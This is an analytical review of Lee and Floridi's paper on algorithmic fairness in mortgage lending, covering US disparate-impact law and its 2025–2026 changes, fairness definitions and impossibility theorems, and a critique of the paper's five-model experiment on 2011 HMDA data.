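# Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Luciano Floridi on algorithmic fairness in mortgage lending

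## The paper, the law it assumes and the data it uses

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat individuals and groups justly. Mortgage lending is one of the field's standard cases because lenders have to predict who will repay, many of the facts that help them predict this also differ by race, and researchers have documented a long history of discrimination against Black borrowers in the United States. Much of the field's work consists of mathematical definitions of fairness. An algorithm is fair under one definition if it approves the same share of each group, and under another if it makes mistakes equally often in each group.

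Lee and Floridi (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, argue that no definition of fairness can settle which algorithm a lender should use. Many of the definitions are incompatible, and a lender learns little about what will happen to its applicants from whether an algorithm passes or fails one. They propose treating fairness as "relational", which means judging a decision process by comparing it with the alternatives, such as other algorithms or a rules-based scorecard. The lender measures how well each candidate serves several concrete goals, then chooses one candidate and makes its priorities explicit. Lee and Floridi try this approach with five models and US mortgage records from 2011.

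*Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending* came out online in 2020 and in print in 2021, in volume 31 of the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. Michelle Seng Ah Lee was then a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge and worked part-time in risk analytics at the consultancy Deloitte, where she specialized in AI ethics frameworks for financial services, according to her Cambridge profile. Luciano Floridi was at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he had supervised Lee during her master's degree. Lee and Floridi write from the standpoint of a single lender choosing a model, and they list the absence of customers' and regulators' perspectives as a limitation.

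### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Like economists, Lee and Floridi divide it into two types. In taste-based discrimination, a prejudiced lender turns away applicants, sometimes reducing its profits. In statistical discrimination, an unprejudiced lender uses race as a rough guide to creditworthiness. The law forbids this too, even where the guide is accurate.

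Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification, even if nobody intended the result. A minimum income requirement may exclude more Black applicants than White ones and still be lawful if the lender can show a legitimate need for it. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court employment case. In 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Court held that people can also bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Lee and Floridi rely on this ruling, though they cite it under the name of Justice Scalia, who dissented.

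A second statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers all kinds of credit and forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of race. Lee and Floridi date this ban to 1974, but the original Act covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race in 1976. In practice, the ban means that a credit model cannot use race as an input, so Lee and Floridi leave race, sex and the minority share of the neighborhood's population out of their main models. They later add race back to see what difference it makes.

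### The law since 2025

Lee and Floridi wrote in 2020 that legal decisions were shifting their focus from disparate treatment to disparate impact. Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability, and it gave those responsible for the two lending statutes 45 days to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact. The order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute.

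The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had recognized an "effects test", its term for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deletes that language and adds a sentence denying that the Act provides for such a test. The agency proposed the change in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the change as proposed. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists a publication date of April 22, 2026 and an effective date of July 21, 2026.

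The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of two statutes. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court relied on the Fair Housing Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to the result of an action rather than its motive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, which the agency reads as banning only intentional discrimination. Opponents answer that the Court used the same words in *Griggs* to describe disparate impact, and that Congress adopted them a few years later with that case in mind. They also cite the 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide.

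So the dispute is largely about how much weight a committee report can carry when the Act's text does not address disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. Supporters of the rule told the agency that only one federal appeals court had directly held that it does, while most others had merely assumed so.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026. In their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they accuse the agency of contradicting fifty years of consistent authority. The plaintiffs include companies that test credit models for bias, according to *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) from Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case runs, and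 written arguments continue until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the majority there may well side with the agency.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers brought the second suit on October 29, 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026, and creditors are subject to the revised regulation unless a court sets the rule aside.

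The revised Regulation B still bans the use of race. A credit-scoring system may use age, within limits, but no other protected characteristic. The regulation also still forbids the deliberate use of a proxy, which is a permitted input, such as loan type, that partly reveals a protected characteristic. It no longer covers the case that concerns Lee and Floridi most, in which a model infers race from loan type and neighborhood income without anyone at the lender intending it. Under the old effects test, an applicant could have challenged the result, and the lender would have had to justify it. On the CFPB's reading, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not apply to such a model at all.

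Disparate impact still applies to mortgage lenders, however, because they are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB's rule does not affect. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) added disparate impact to its regulations under that Act in 2013 and proposed deleting those regulations in January 2026 (HUD, 2026). In August, a supplemental notice still described the deletion as a proposal and said it would leave interpretation of the Act to the courts (HUD, 2026). Even if HUD completes the deletion, the 2015 ruling stands until the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. Some state laws also recognize disparate impact. Lee and Floridi's legal reason for monitoring how a model's refusals affect Black applicants therefore still holds, though it is weaker than it was in 2020, mainly because federal agencies have stopped pursuing disparate impact.

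### Why lending records may misstate risk

Even a lender that wants only to predict repayment, and has no interest in race, will learn from past records. Lee and Floridi give reasons why those records may overstate or understate how likely Black borrowers are to repay.

Three mechanisms could make Black applicants look riskier than they are. First, lenders can discriminate before anyone applies, through their choices about which areas to serve and where to advertise. Fewer people from heavily minority neighborhoods then apply, so the records contain too few of them. Second, lenders can treat people unequally once they inquire or apply. The evidence comes from paired audits, in which researchers send people with comparable finances and different racial backgrounds to ask about a mortgage. In a Chicago audit that Lee and Floridi cite, lenders quoted Black testers lower loan amounts on average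 and gave them less information and help. Third, a lender never finds out whether a person it refused would have repaid, so if it wrongly refuses creditworthy Black applicants, no later repayment corrects the mistake.

The paper should treat the missing outcomes a little more carefully. They leave an existing error in the risk estimate uncorrected, but don't by themselves raise or lower the estimate. The estimate rises when someone treats past refusals as evidence of default, because each unjustly refused applicant is then recorded as a bad borrower.

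Discrimination elsewhere in the economy may also make some applicants riskier than the records show. If employers lay off Black workers first, a Black applicant's income is less secure than a White applicant's income of the same size. A model that uses only the size of the income will then underestimate the Black applicant's chance of default. Lee and Floridi say that race could be the only available proxy for this risk. Their better suggestion is to measure income volatility directly, since it varies a good deal within each racial group.

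The evidence for the two directions is not equally strong. Audits have directly observed unequal treatment, whereas Lee and Floridi offer the unstable incomes as something "it is possible to imagine". They also review an older dispute among economists. A well-known study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to be refused even after controlling for default risk and loan characteristics. Other economists replied that Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers with similar recorded features, so lenders might simply be responding to risk. Critics of that reply pointed out that nobody can control for every cause of default, and that a difference in averages does not show that race itself makes anyone less creditworthy. Lee and Floridi do not estimate which error is larger, and could not have done so with the data they use.

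### The 2011 sample

Those data, usually called HMDA data, are records of US mortgage applications collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The law applies to lenders above a certain size that are active in metropolitan areas, and according to an estimate in the paper, the records cover 90% of new first-lien mortgages. Each record in the 2011 file includes the applicant's race and income, the lender's decision, the size, type and purpose of the loan, and some facts about the property and its neighborhood. The public file does not include credit scores or show whether borrowers repaid.

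Lee and Floridi kept only Black and non-Hispanic White applicants, because earlier studies had found the widest gaps between these two groups. They dropped the 3.2% of records with a missing income or location, then drew 50,000 approved and 50,000 denied applications at random from the rest. A balanced sample makes a model's accuracy easy to interpret, since guessing would be right 50% of the time.

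The sample contains no repayment data. Lee and Floridi often write of predicting default, but the only outcome in the data is the lender's decision in 2011. A model that scores well on such data has learned to imitate loan officers and the rules they followed, including any unfairness in them. It may or may not be good at picking out people who will repay. Lee and Floridi take their reason for choosing 2011 from an earlier study of default. House prices rose for people who borrowed that year, so any defaults probably reflect the borrower's own circumstances and not a general slump. This is a sound reason for studying defaults in the 2011 loans, but it has no bearing on a study of approvals.

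Lee and Floridi acknowledge much of this. They say the public data cannot support conclusions about discrimination in actual lending, and that they use the sample only to demonstrate a method.

### The four-fifths calculation

Lee and Floridi go further than this disclaimer allows in one place, where they class the lenders' decisions as having disparate impact. The four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favored group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. In the sample, lenders approved 29% of Black applicants and 52% of White applicants, so the approval rate for Black applicants was 55.8% of the rate for White applicants.

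But the 29% and 52% approval rates are products of the sampling. Lenders approved 75.6% of applications in the full data, and Lee and Floridi reduced this to 50% by drawing equal numbers of approvals and denials. The paper does not correct for this, but one can do so roughly by weighting each approval in the sample by 75.6/50, or about 1.51, and each denial by 24.4/50, or about 0.49. For every 100 Black applicants in the sample, the 29 approvals then have a total weight of 43.8 and the 71 denials a total weight of 34.6, which gives an approval rate of 43.8/78.5, or about 56%. The same calculation gives about 77% for White applicants.

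| | Black applicants | White applicants | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, balanced sample | 29% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Approved, reweighted (approximate) | 56% | 77% | 0.73 |
| Denied, balanced sample | 71% | 48% | 1.5 |
| Denied, reweighted (approximate) | 44% | 23% | 1.9 |

As a check, the correction implies that White applicants made up 92.7% of the full data, close to the paper's own figure of 92.9%.

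The corrected ratio of about 73% is still below 80%, so Lee and Floridi's conclusion under the rule holds, but by a much smaller margin. The disparity in denials, however, grows with reweighting. Black applicants were about one and a half times as likely as White applicants to be refused in the sample, and nearly twice as likely in the reweighted figures. Whether the approval ratio or the denial ratio looks alarming depends on how common approval is, and this is a weakness of any fixed threshold on approval rates.

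Lee and Floridi call the 80% threshold "rather arbitrary", and it was written for hiring. In a lending case, a low ratio would at most be a first step in showing discrimination. The lender could reply that the two groups differed in credit history or debts, and a court would want to know whether they did. The 2011 HMDA data cannot be used to check this because they do not include credit scores.

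## The argument against a single mathematical test of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and software toolkits now test models against them and report a pass or a fail. Lee and Floridi are right that the definitions conflict, though they misstate several definitions and one theorem. It is less clear that this conflict makes fairness relational.

### Definitions that compare groups

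Most of the definitions use four counts to compare a model's results for two groups. In Lee and Floridi's scheme, a "positive" is a predicted default. A true positive (TP) is an applicant who is denied a loan and would have defaulted, while a false positive (FP) is denied a loan but would have repaid it. A false negative (FN) gets a loan and defaults, and a true negative (TN) gets a loan and repays it.

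| Definition | What must be equal in the two groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants refused, and so the share approved | (TP + FP) / all applicants |
| Equal opportunity | Share of creditworthy applicants wrongly refused (the false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equalized odds | The false positive rate, and also the share of defaulters caught (the true positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) and TP / (TP + FN) |
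| Predictive parity | Share of default predictions that are right | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Positive class balance | Average predicted risk among people who would default | Sum of their scores / (TP + FN) |
| Negative class balance | Average predicted risk among people who would repay | Sum of their scores / (FP + TN) |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates regardless of who can repay. Incomes differ between racial groups and affect repayment, so to equalize its rates a lender may have to approve people it expects to default or refuse people it expects to repay. Lee and Floridi also describe this definition loosely, saying it could mean approving equal numbers, such as 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants. With the 9,350 Black and 90,650 White applicants in their example, the approval rates would then be 10.7% and 1.1%.

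The other definitions take repayment into account, but they are hard for a lender to measure. The lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot tell its true positives from its false positives, and every definition except demographic parity depends on that distinction. Lee and Floridi add that these measures treat the recorded outcomes as correct, even if discrimination shaped them.

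Even with perfect records, unequal error rates would be hard to interpret. Lee and Floridi cite Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who argue that these differences reflect how risk is spread within each group more than the quality of the decisions. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk accurately and refuses everyone above the same cutoff. The two groups' error rates will usually still differ if their risks are spread differently around that cutoff.

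The toolkits also need a threshold for passing, such as a disparity below 10%. Lee and Floridi call such thresholds arbitrary because they are not tied to what happens to applicants. They ask whether a 30-point change in predictive parity should outweigh a 15-point change in class balance. Answering that requires knowing how many people would gain or lose a loan.

### Mistakes in the paper's definitions

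Lee and Floridi's formulas do not always match their explanations. They define equal opportunity as equal false negative rates, but explain it as giving creditworthy applicants of each race a similar chance of approval. If a positive is a predicted default, a false negative is a defaulter who gets a loan, so the formula compares approval rates among defaulters rather than among people who would repay.

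The explanation is the right one. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who introduced equal opportunity, used "positive" for the favorable outcome, such as repaying a loan. Lee and Floridi seem to have kept the formula but reversed the labels. They make the same switch when they explain equal false positive rates and the two class-balance conditions. The mistake is easy to make because, as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out, the right error rate to equalize depends on how one defines the label. Equalized odds is unaffected by the switch because it covers both rates.

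Lee and Floridi's formula for predictive parity is correct, but their explanation of it is not, and relabeling does not fix it. They say that creditworthy applicants should have the same probability of being predicted to repay, regardless of race. That is equal opportunity, because it compares true positive rates with repayment as the positive outcome. Predictive parity requires that, of the people the model expects to default, the same share in each group would actually default.

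### Why the conditions conflict

Equalized odds and predictive parity usually cannot both hold. This became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The tool's maker replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in the COMPAS data (51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants).

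When two groups default at different rates, a lending model can be equally accurate for both by two measures and still wrongly refuse a larger share of one group's creditworthy applicants. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with default rates of 10% and 20%, and the lender refuses everyone the model predicts will default. In each group, the model identifies 60% of the defaulters, and 60% of its default predictions are right. In the first group, it identifies 60 of the 100 defaulters and makes 100 default predictions, of which 40 are wrong. The lender therefore refuses 40 of the 900 people who would have repaid, or 4.4%. In the second group, the model identifies 120 of the 200 defaulters and makes 200 default predictions, of which 80 are wrong, so the lender refuses 80 of the 800 people who would have repaid, or 10%.

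Chouldechova gives the general formula:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Here p is the default rate, PPV is the share of default predictions that are right, and TPR is the share of defaulters correctly predicted to default. If default rates differ between groups, a lender can equalize any two of the other three quantities, but the third will differ.

| | Defaulters caught | Default predictions that are right | Creditworthy applicants refused |
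|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 60% | 4.4% |
| Second group, with predictive parity and equal true positive rates | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Second group, with equalized odds | 60% | 77% | 4.4% |
| Second group, with predictive parity and equal opportunity | 27% | 60% | 4.4% |

So a model can satisfy predictive parity and have one error rate equal across groups, but the other error rate will then differ, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also notes. In the last row, this gap means that the model approves nearly three-quarters of the defaulters in the second group.

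The conflict disappears if the two groups default equally often or the model predicts perfectly. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) extends the second exception to any model that makes no false positives, even if it misses some defaulters. The conflict is mild when default rates are close. With rates of 10% and 11%, the model in the example would refuse 4.4% and 4.9% of creditworthy applicants.

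Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 20% of the people in each group with a score of 20% default. Scores can meet this condition and the two class-balance conditions only if the groups have equal default rates or prediction is perfect.

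Let m1 be the average score of people who would default and m0 the average score of people who would repay. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its default rate, p, so p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0 = p. This rearranges to (1 − p) × m0 = p × (1 − m1). If m1 and m0 are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless m0 is 0 and m1 is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, so allowing small departures from the conditions does not remove the problem.

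Lee and Floridi report this theorem with demographic parity in place of calibration, though Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that demographic parity is a separate requirement. Their version is also false as stated, because a model that gives everyone the same score satisfies all three conditions. If demographic parity means equal average scores, no score can satisfy all three conditions when default rates differ between groups and defaulters score higher on average than people who repay. Lee and Floridi's broader conclusion, that no realistic model can meet every definition of fairness, is still correct.

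### Proxies for race and for risk

Individual fairness requires similar predictions for similar applicants, or Ŷ(i) ≈ Ŷ(j) when applicants i and j are alike, where Ŷ is the prediction. It is hard to decide which applicants count as alike. Lee and Floridi argue that in mortgage lending nobody can do this independently of race, because the facts that help predict risk also carry information about race.

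Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have received the same prediction as a member of another race:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the applicant's other recorded features, and A←a′ means changing the applicant's race to a′ along with everything that race would have affected. A Black applicant who had been White might have had a different job, income and neighborhood, so changing only the entry on the form is not enough. The lender would need a causal model of all this, and Lee and Floridi point out that the causes of mortgage default are too poorly understood to build one.

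Lee and Floridi's main evidence that race and risk are hard to separate comes from FHA-insured loans. They fitted a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether an applicant was Black from the other inputs. For a reference applicant with median values for income and the other numerical inputs, the modeled probability of being Black was 36.16% with an FHA-insured loan and 19.38% without one. In another regression, having an FHA-insured loan was associated with a lower chance of approval. They conclude that loan type is a proxy for both race and risk.

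The gap of about 17 points applies only to that profile, which is not typical, since just 9.3% of the sample was Black. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, the odds ratio applies to every profile. Here, an FHA-insured loan multiplies the odds that an applicant is Black by about 2.4, which would raise a 5% probability to about 11%. Loan type therefore provides some, but limited, information about race. The second regression links loan type to approval, not to default.

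The result also does not explain why Black applicants more often have FHA-insured loans. Lee and Floridi connect this to an audit that found lenders encouraging minority borrowers to consider these loans, which are considered more expensive. But FHA-insured loans also allow smaller down payments and weaker credit histories than many conventional loans, so differences in wealth could produce the same pattern. If lenders steer Black customers toward these loans, a model that penalizes the loan type penalizes those customers for having been steered. But the loan type may help the lender predict risk if it reflects a small down payment.

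A lender doesn't become neutral by leaving race out of its decisions. It may still be possible, though, to separate a variable's link to race from its link to risk. With repayment data, a lender could check whether loan type predicts default among Black applicants and White applicants separately. It would still have to decide whether to hold a risk against an applicant when discrimination had helped cause that risk.

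### From conflict to comparison

The theorems show that a model cannot meet every condition, but one condition could still be the right one. Someone who thinks fairness is predictive parity can accept unequal error rates as a consequence. Lee and Floridi therefore also need the premise that several of the conditions express legitimate demands. Kleinberg and colleagues lend this some support when they say that almost any way of assigning risk scores, human or algorithmic, can naturally be criticized as biased, though they don't recommend a way to settle the conflict.

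Even with that premise, "fairness is relational" could mean two things. It could be advice to choose a model by comparing it with the alternatives. This is sensible, because a lender that rejects every imperfect model still has to decide who gets a loan, and its loan officers are imperfect too. It could also be a claim about what fairness is, that a model is fair if it does better than the alternatives. The conflict between the conditions doesn't support this second claim, because the best available model could still be unfair.

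The contrast with absolute tests is also less sharp than Lee and Floridi suggest. A lender can compare models by their gaps in false positive rates as well as by their Black denial rates, and Lee and Floridi allow for measures of this kind. Their real change is to compare loans and refusals, which are meaningful to a lender, instead of gaps between rates. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) goes further, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. That criticism also applies to Lee and Floridi's measures, because accuracy and denial rates calculated from old records are statistical properties too.

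Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, similarly questions whether formal trade-offs, such as the one between accuracy and fairness, should be read as direct conflicts between social values. If the more accurate models in a comparison also refuse more Black applicants, that result describes only those models and that dataset, and does not prove that a lender has to choose between wider access to credit and better treatment of Black applicants.

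### One criterion or a considered trade-off

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, the philosopher Hinsch (2026) thinks the supposed impossibility of fairness rests on a confusion between procedural fairness, which is about how a procedure treats individuals, and distributive justice, which is about the resulting shares of benefits and burdens. Hinsch gives procedural fairness a single formal criterion, equal predictive values. Predictions of default must be right equally often in each group, and so must predictions of repayment.

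Hinsch mainly argues that the lender has the prediction but not the outcome when it decides. A false positive rate describes people who would repay, and the lender needs a model because it can't yet identify them. It can identify the people the model has flagged, and predictive values describe that group. Hinsch adds that if default rates differ between groups, a model with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates, so unequal error rates alone are not a sign of bias.

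The criterion permits large differences between groups. If the default rates are again 10% and 20%, and 60% of default predictions and 95% of repayment predictions are right in both groups, the model must refuse 9% of the first group and 27% of the second. It wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants in the first group and 14% in the second. Hinsch would call this procedurally fair but could still object to the outcome, because distributive justice requires proportionate burdens on individuals and a just overall distribution.

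Predictive parity is flawed even as a test of procedure. Chouldechova notes that a well-calibrated score can fail it at a given cutoff. Suppose a lender estimates risk accurately and refuses everyone above 20%. If the refused applicants have an average risk of 30% in one group and 40% in the other, the lender's predictions of default are right 30% of the time for the first group and 40% for the second. The lender fails the test even though it has treated equal risks equally. To pass, it might have to use different cutoffs for different races, which is disparate treatment. Hinsch allows some tolerance, but that helps only if the gap between the groups is small.

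Hinsch's practical warning is harder to dismiss. If every definition is equally valid, developers can pick the one that suits their business, which Hinsch calls "fairness shopping". Lee and Floridi allow this because they leave the choice to the lender and mainly ask it to state its priorities. A lender could do so by stating that profit comes first.

In *Fair-Enough AI*, the law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) would give developers much of this freedom. They complain that regulators list values without ranking them, then criticize companies for falling short on any one of them. One of their examples is a lender accused of charging graduates of a historically Black university more to refinance student loans. The study behind the accusation compared fictional graduates of only three universities, and Bambauer and Zarsky ask how much accuracy a lender should give up by ignoring which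 university an applicant attended.

Lee and Floridi say a developer must first remove every flaw that it can fix without much harm to another goal. Their example is a health-care algorithm that used past spending to measure medical need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. A better measure could reduce this bias without making the algorithm less fair in other ways. Once no such improvements remain, they would accept any conscientious choice between the competing goals as "fair enough", unless the law sets a priority. A lender therefore has to do more than pick the best of five models, because it must also look for a better one. But a developer that hasn't searched very hard for a fix may wrongly conclude that a flaw is unavoidable.

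Hinsch holds that the definitions of fairness do not compete, because one answers a question about procedure and the other a question about outcomes. Bambauer and Zarsky instead see several kinds of fairness to balance. The single-cutoff case favors their view, because it involves a conflict between two plausible demands on the procedure itself.

### Whether a comparison can condemn every option

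Ranking models identifies the best of them, even if all of them are bad. If five models are trained on the decisions of a lender that refused nearly everyone from Black neighborhoods, one will have the lowest Black denial rate, but comparing the five will not show that they are all unjust. Showing that requires an outside standard, such as a legal ban or a maximum denial rate, or a better option to compare them with. Bambauer and Zarsky suggest first asking whether to rank people at all, since a lottery or a queue can sometimes replace a prediction. That would rarely suit mortgages, because a lender loses money if it ignores risk.

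Lee and Floridi use standards that a comparison between models cannot supply, though they don't present them that way. They tell lenders to check whether using each proxy is justifiable and to review why staff recommend FHA-insured loans. They also expect regulators to say what level of risk is acceptable.

Lee's 2019 essay, *Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions*, had already described fairness as relational. It proposed charting each model's overall benefit against its harm to protected groups, and illustrated the idea with a sketch but no data. It also proposed weighing accuracy against interpretability, which the 2020 paper discusses only briefly. Lee wrote that, after measuring the trade-offs, it was still important to consider whether the disparity between groups was "fair and justified". The four steps that summarize the 2020 method keep only a narrower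 check on proxies.

Lee and Floridi developed the idea further with Jatinder Singh, a computer scientist at Cambridge, in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021). They propose "Key Ethics Indicators", measures of whether an algorithm fits the decision-maker's values. The decision-maker first states which inequalities affect the outcome, such as inherited wealth or discrimination by employers, and which ones the model should correct. The indicators also cover welfare and freedom. A borrower who defaults ends up with damaged credit, so approving more people does not always benefit them. Many missed payments disappear from US credit reports after seven years, which may make predictions less accurate but gives borrowers a fresh start.

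The 2021 paper repeats the mistaken explanation of predictive parity and the mismatched explanation of equal opportunity. It also calls approved loans that default false positives, after defining them as false negatives. But it handles the problem of unjust options better than the 2020 paper does. It says that intervention is necessary when people's basic autonomy is at stake, and that this should constrain any definition of fairness. Such a constraint could rule out every model on a lender's list.

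## The computer experiment: five models compared on 2011 and 2021 data

Lee and Floridi try out their approach on five standard models. Each learns from the 2011 sample to predict whether a lender approved an application:

- Logistic regression gives each input a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
- Nearest neighbors finds the five most similar past applications and goes with the majority.
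- A decision tree sorts applications with a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs.
- Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were unrelated.
- A random forest grows many decision trees on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions.

To measure accuracy, Lee and Floridi split the sample into ten parts, train each model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has been used for testing.

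### From goals to a chart

The method has four steps. The lender first chooses its goals and a measure for each. It then builds several models and calculates the measures for each one. Third, it checks whether it can justify using inputs that act as proxies for race. The finding about FHA-insured loans came from this step. Finally, it picks the model that best fits its priorities.

Lee and Floridi choose two goals, financial inclusion and a low Black denial rate, and plot the models on a chart with one axis for each. Financial inclusion normally means giving more people access to financial services. Here it is the expected value of a $1 billion loan portfolio, under these assumptions:

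- The lenders of 2011 were always right. Everyone they approved repaid in full, and everyone they refused would have defaulted.
- A single lender has $1 billion. It ranks applicants by their predicted probability of repayment and lends to the safest first until the money runs out.
- Each loan returns the full amount or nothing, and interest doesn't count.
- Black and White borrowers get the same terms.
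- The chance that a loan is good equals the model's overall accuracy.

A model that is 60% accurate therefore has an expected value of $600 million, which the paper equates with 4,000 loans of $150,000, the median loan size in the sample. Random guessing would give $500 million.

The Black denial rate is the share of Black applicants the model would refuse, whether or not they would have repaid.

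### The two main comparisons

| Change of model | Expected value | In median loans | Black denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From naive Bayes to random forest | $55.27 million higher | 368 | 10.7 points lower |
| From logistic regression to decision tree | $15.6 million higher | 103 | 3.8 points higher |

The random forest does better than naive Bayes on both measures, so a lender with only these two goals would prefer it to naive Bayes. Lee and Floridi point out that a lender might still reject the random forest because its decisions are hard to explain. Choosing between the decision tree and logistic regression involves a trade-off, because the tree is more accurate but refuses more Black applicants.

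The more accurate models tended to refuse more Black applicants. Lee had called this pattern an assumption that needed testing in her 2019 essay, but five models are a weak test, especially since naive Bayes doesn't fit the pattern. Lee and Floridi suggest that naive Bayes relies too heavily on proxies for race. This is plausible because the sample has several overlapping measures of neighborhood income, and naive Bayes treats them as unrelated, so it counts much the same information more than once.

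The gap between the decision tree and logistic regression is also small. On a $1 billion portfolio, $15.6 million is 1.56 percentage points of accuracy, and the paper does not test whether differences between models are statistically significant. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes rules of thumb that financial institutions use when they look for less discriminatory alternatives, such as considering any model within one or two percentage points of the current one. A lender following that rule could treat logistic regression as an acceptable substitute for the tree, which would make the hard choice on the chart fairly easy.

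### Adding race as an input

Lee and Floridi then gave the models the applicant's race and ran them again. They reasoned that if a model can already infer race from the other inputs, adding it should make little difference. Accuracy did change very little. They compared the ten test results with and without race for each model:

| Model | t-statistic | p-value | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
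| Random forest | 4.04 | 0.0029 | Yes, more accurate |
| Decision tree | 2.41 | 0.040 | Yes, more accurate |
| Logistic regression | 1.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.56 | 0.59 | No |
| Naive Bayes | −6.22 | 0.00015 | Yes, less accurate |

The paper says that nearest neighbors also became less accurate, but the model's positive t-statistic implies a slight improvement. The result for the decision tree is weak because one p-value of 0.04 is not very surprising among five tests, and because the training sets overlap, so the ten results are less independent than they look.

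Adding race as an input tended to raise the Black denial rate, but switching models changed the rate more. Lee and Floridi conclude that the choice of model matters more than whether race is an input, and that leaving race out does not prevent a model from using it.

Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. Accuracy might also have stayed the same because race had little bearing on the lenders' decisions once the other inputs were known. Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because only about 9% of the sample is Black. If knowing race corrected the prediction for one Black applicant in ten, accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point.

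The researchers got better evidence by training the same five types of model to predict race. The random forest, nearest neighbors and naive Bayes models did this better than the other two. The inputs therefore contain some information about race, but this does not prove that the loan models use it.

### Problems with the measures

Lee and Floridi measure financial inclusion as accuracy multiplied by $1 billion, so a model can score higher by copying past lenders' unjust refusals. The measure also does not count how many people get loans. The lender hands out the full $1 billion, about 6,700 median loans, under every model. On Lee and Floridi's assumptions, the 368 loans gained by switching to the random forest are loans that borrowers repay instead of defaulting on, although they describe them as new loans.

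Overall accuracy is also the wrong number for calculating repayment, because it includes correct refusals, which earn the lender nothing. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and compare a strict model with a lenient one:

| | Approved, repay | Approved, default | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default | Accuracy | Approved loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 240 | 60 | 260 | 440 | 68% | 80% |
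| Lenient model | 440 | 260 | 60 | 240 | 68% | 63% |

The paper's formula would value both portfolios at $680 million. If the lender spread its money evenly over the approved applicants, it would get back $800 million with the strict model and about $630 million with the lenient one. A lender that funds the safest applicants first would do better with either model, but its returns would then depend on how well the model ranks the people at the top of the list. Nearest neighbors can barely rank them, because with five neighbors it has only six possible scores, so many applicants will tie for first place.

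The two axes also seem to describe different groups of people. If the lender stopped after 6,700 loans, it would refuse about 93% of the 100,000 applicants in the sample, whichever model it used. The denial rates appear to ignore this limit and count everyone the model classifies as a refusal. Applying both measures to the whole sample makes the trade-off easier to weigh than 103 loans against 3.8 percentage points. Compared with logistic regression, the decision tree agrees with the lenders on about 1,560 more applications and refuses about 355 more Black applicants.

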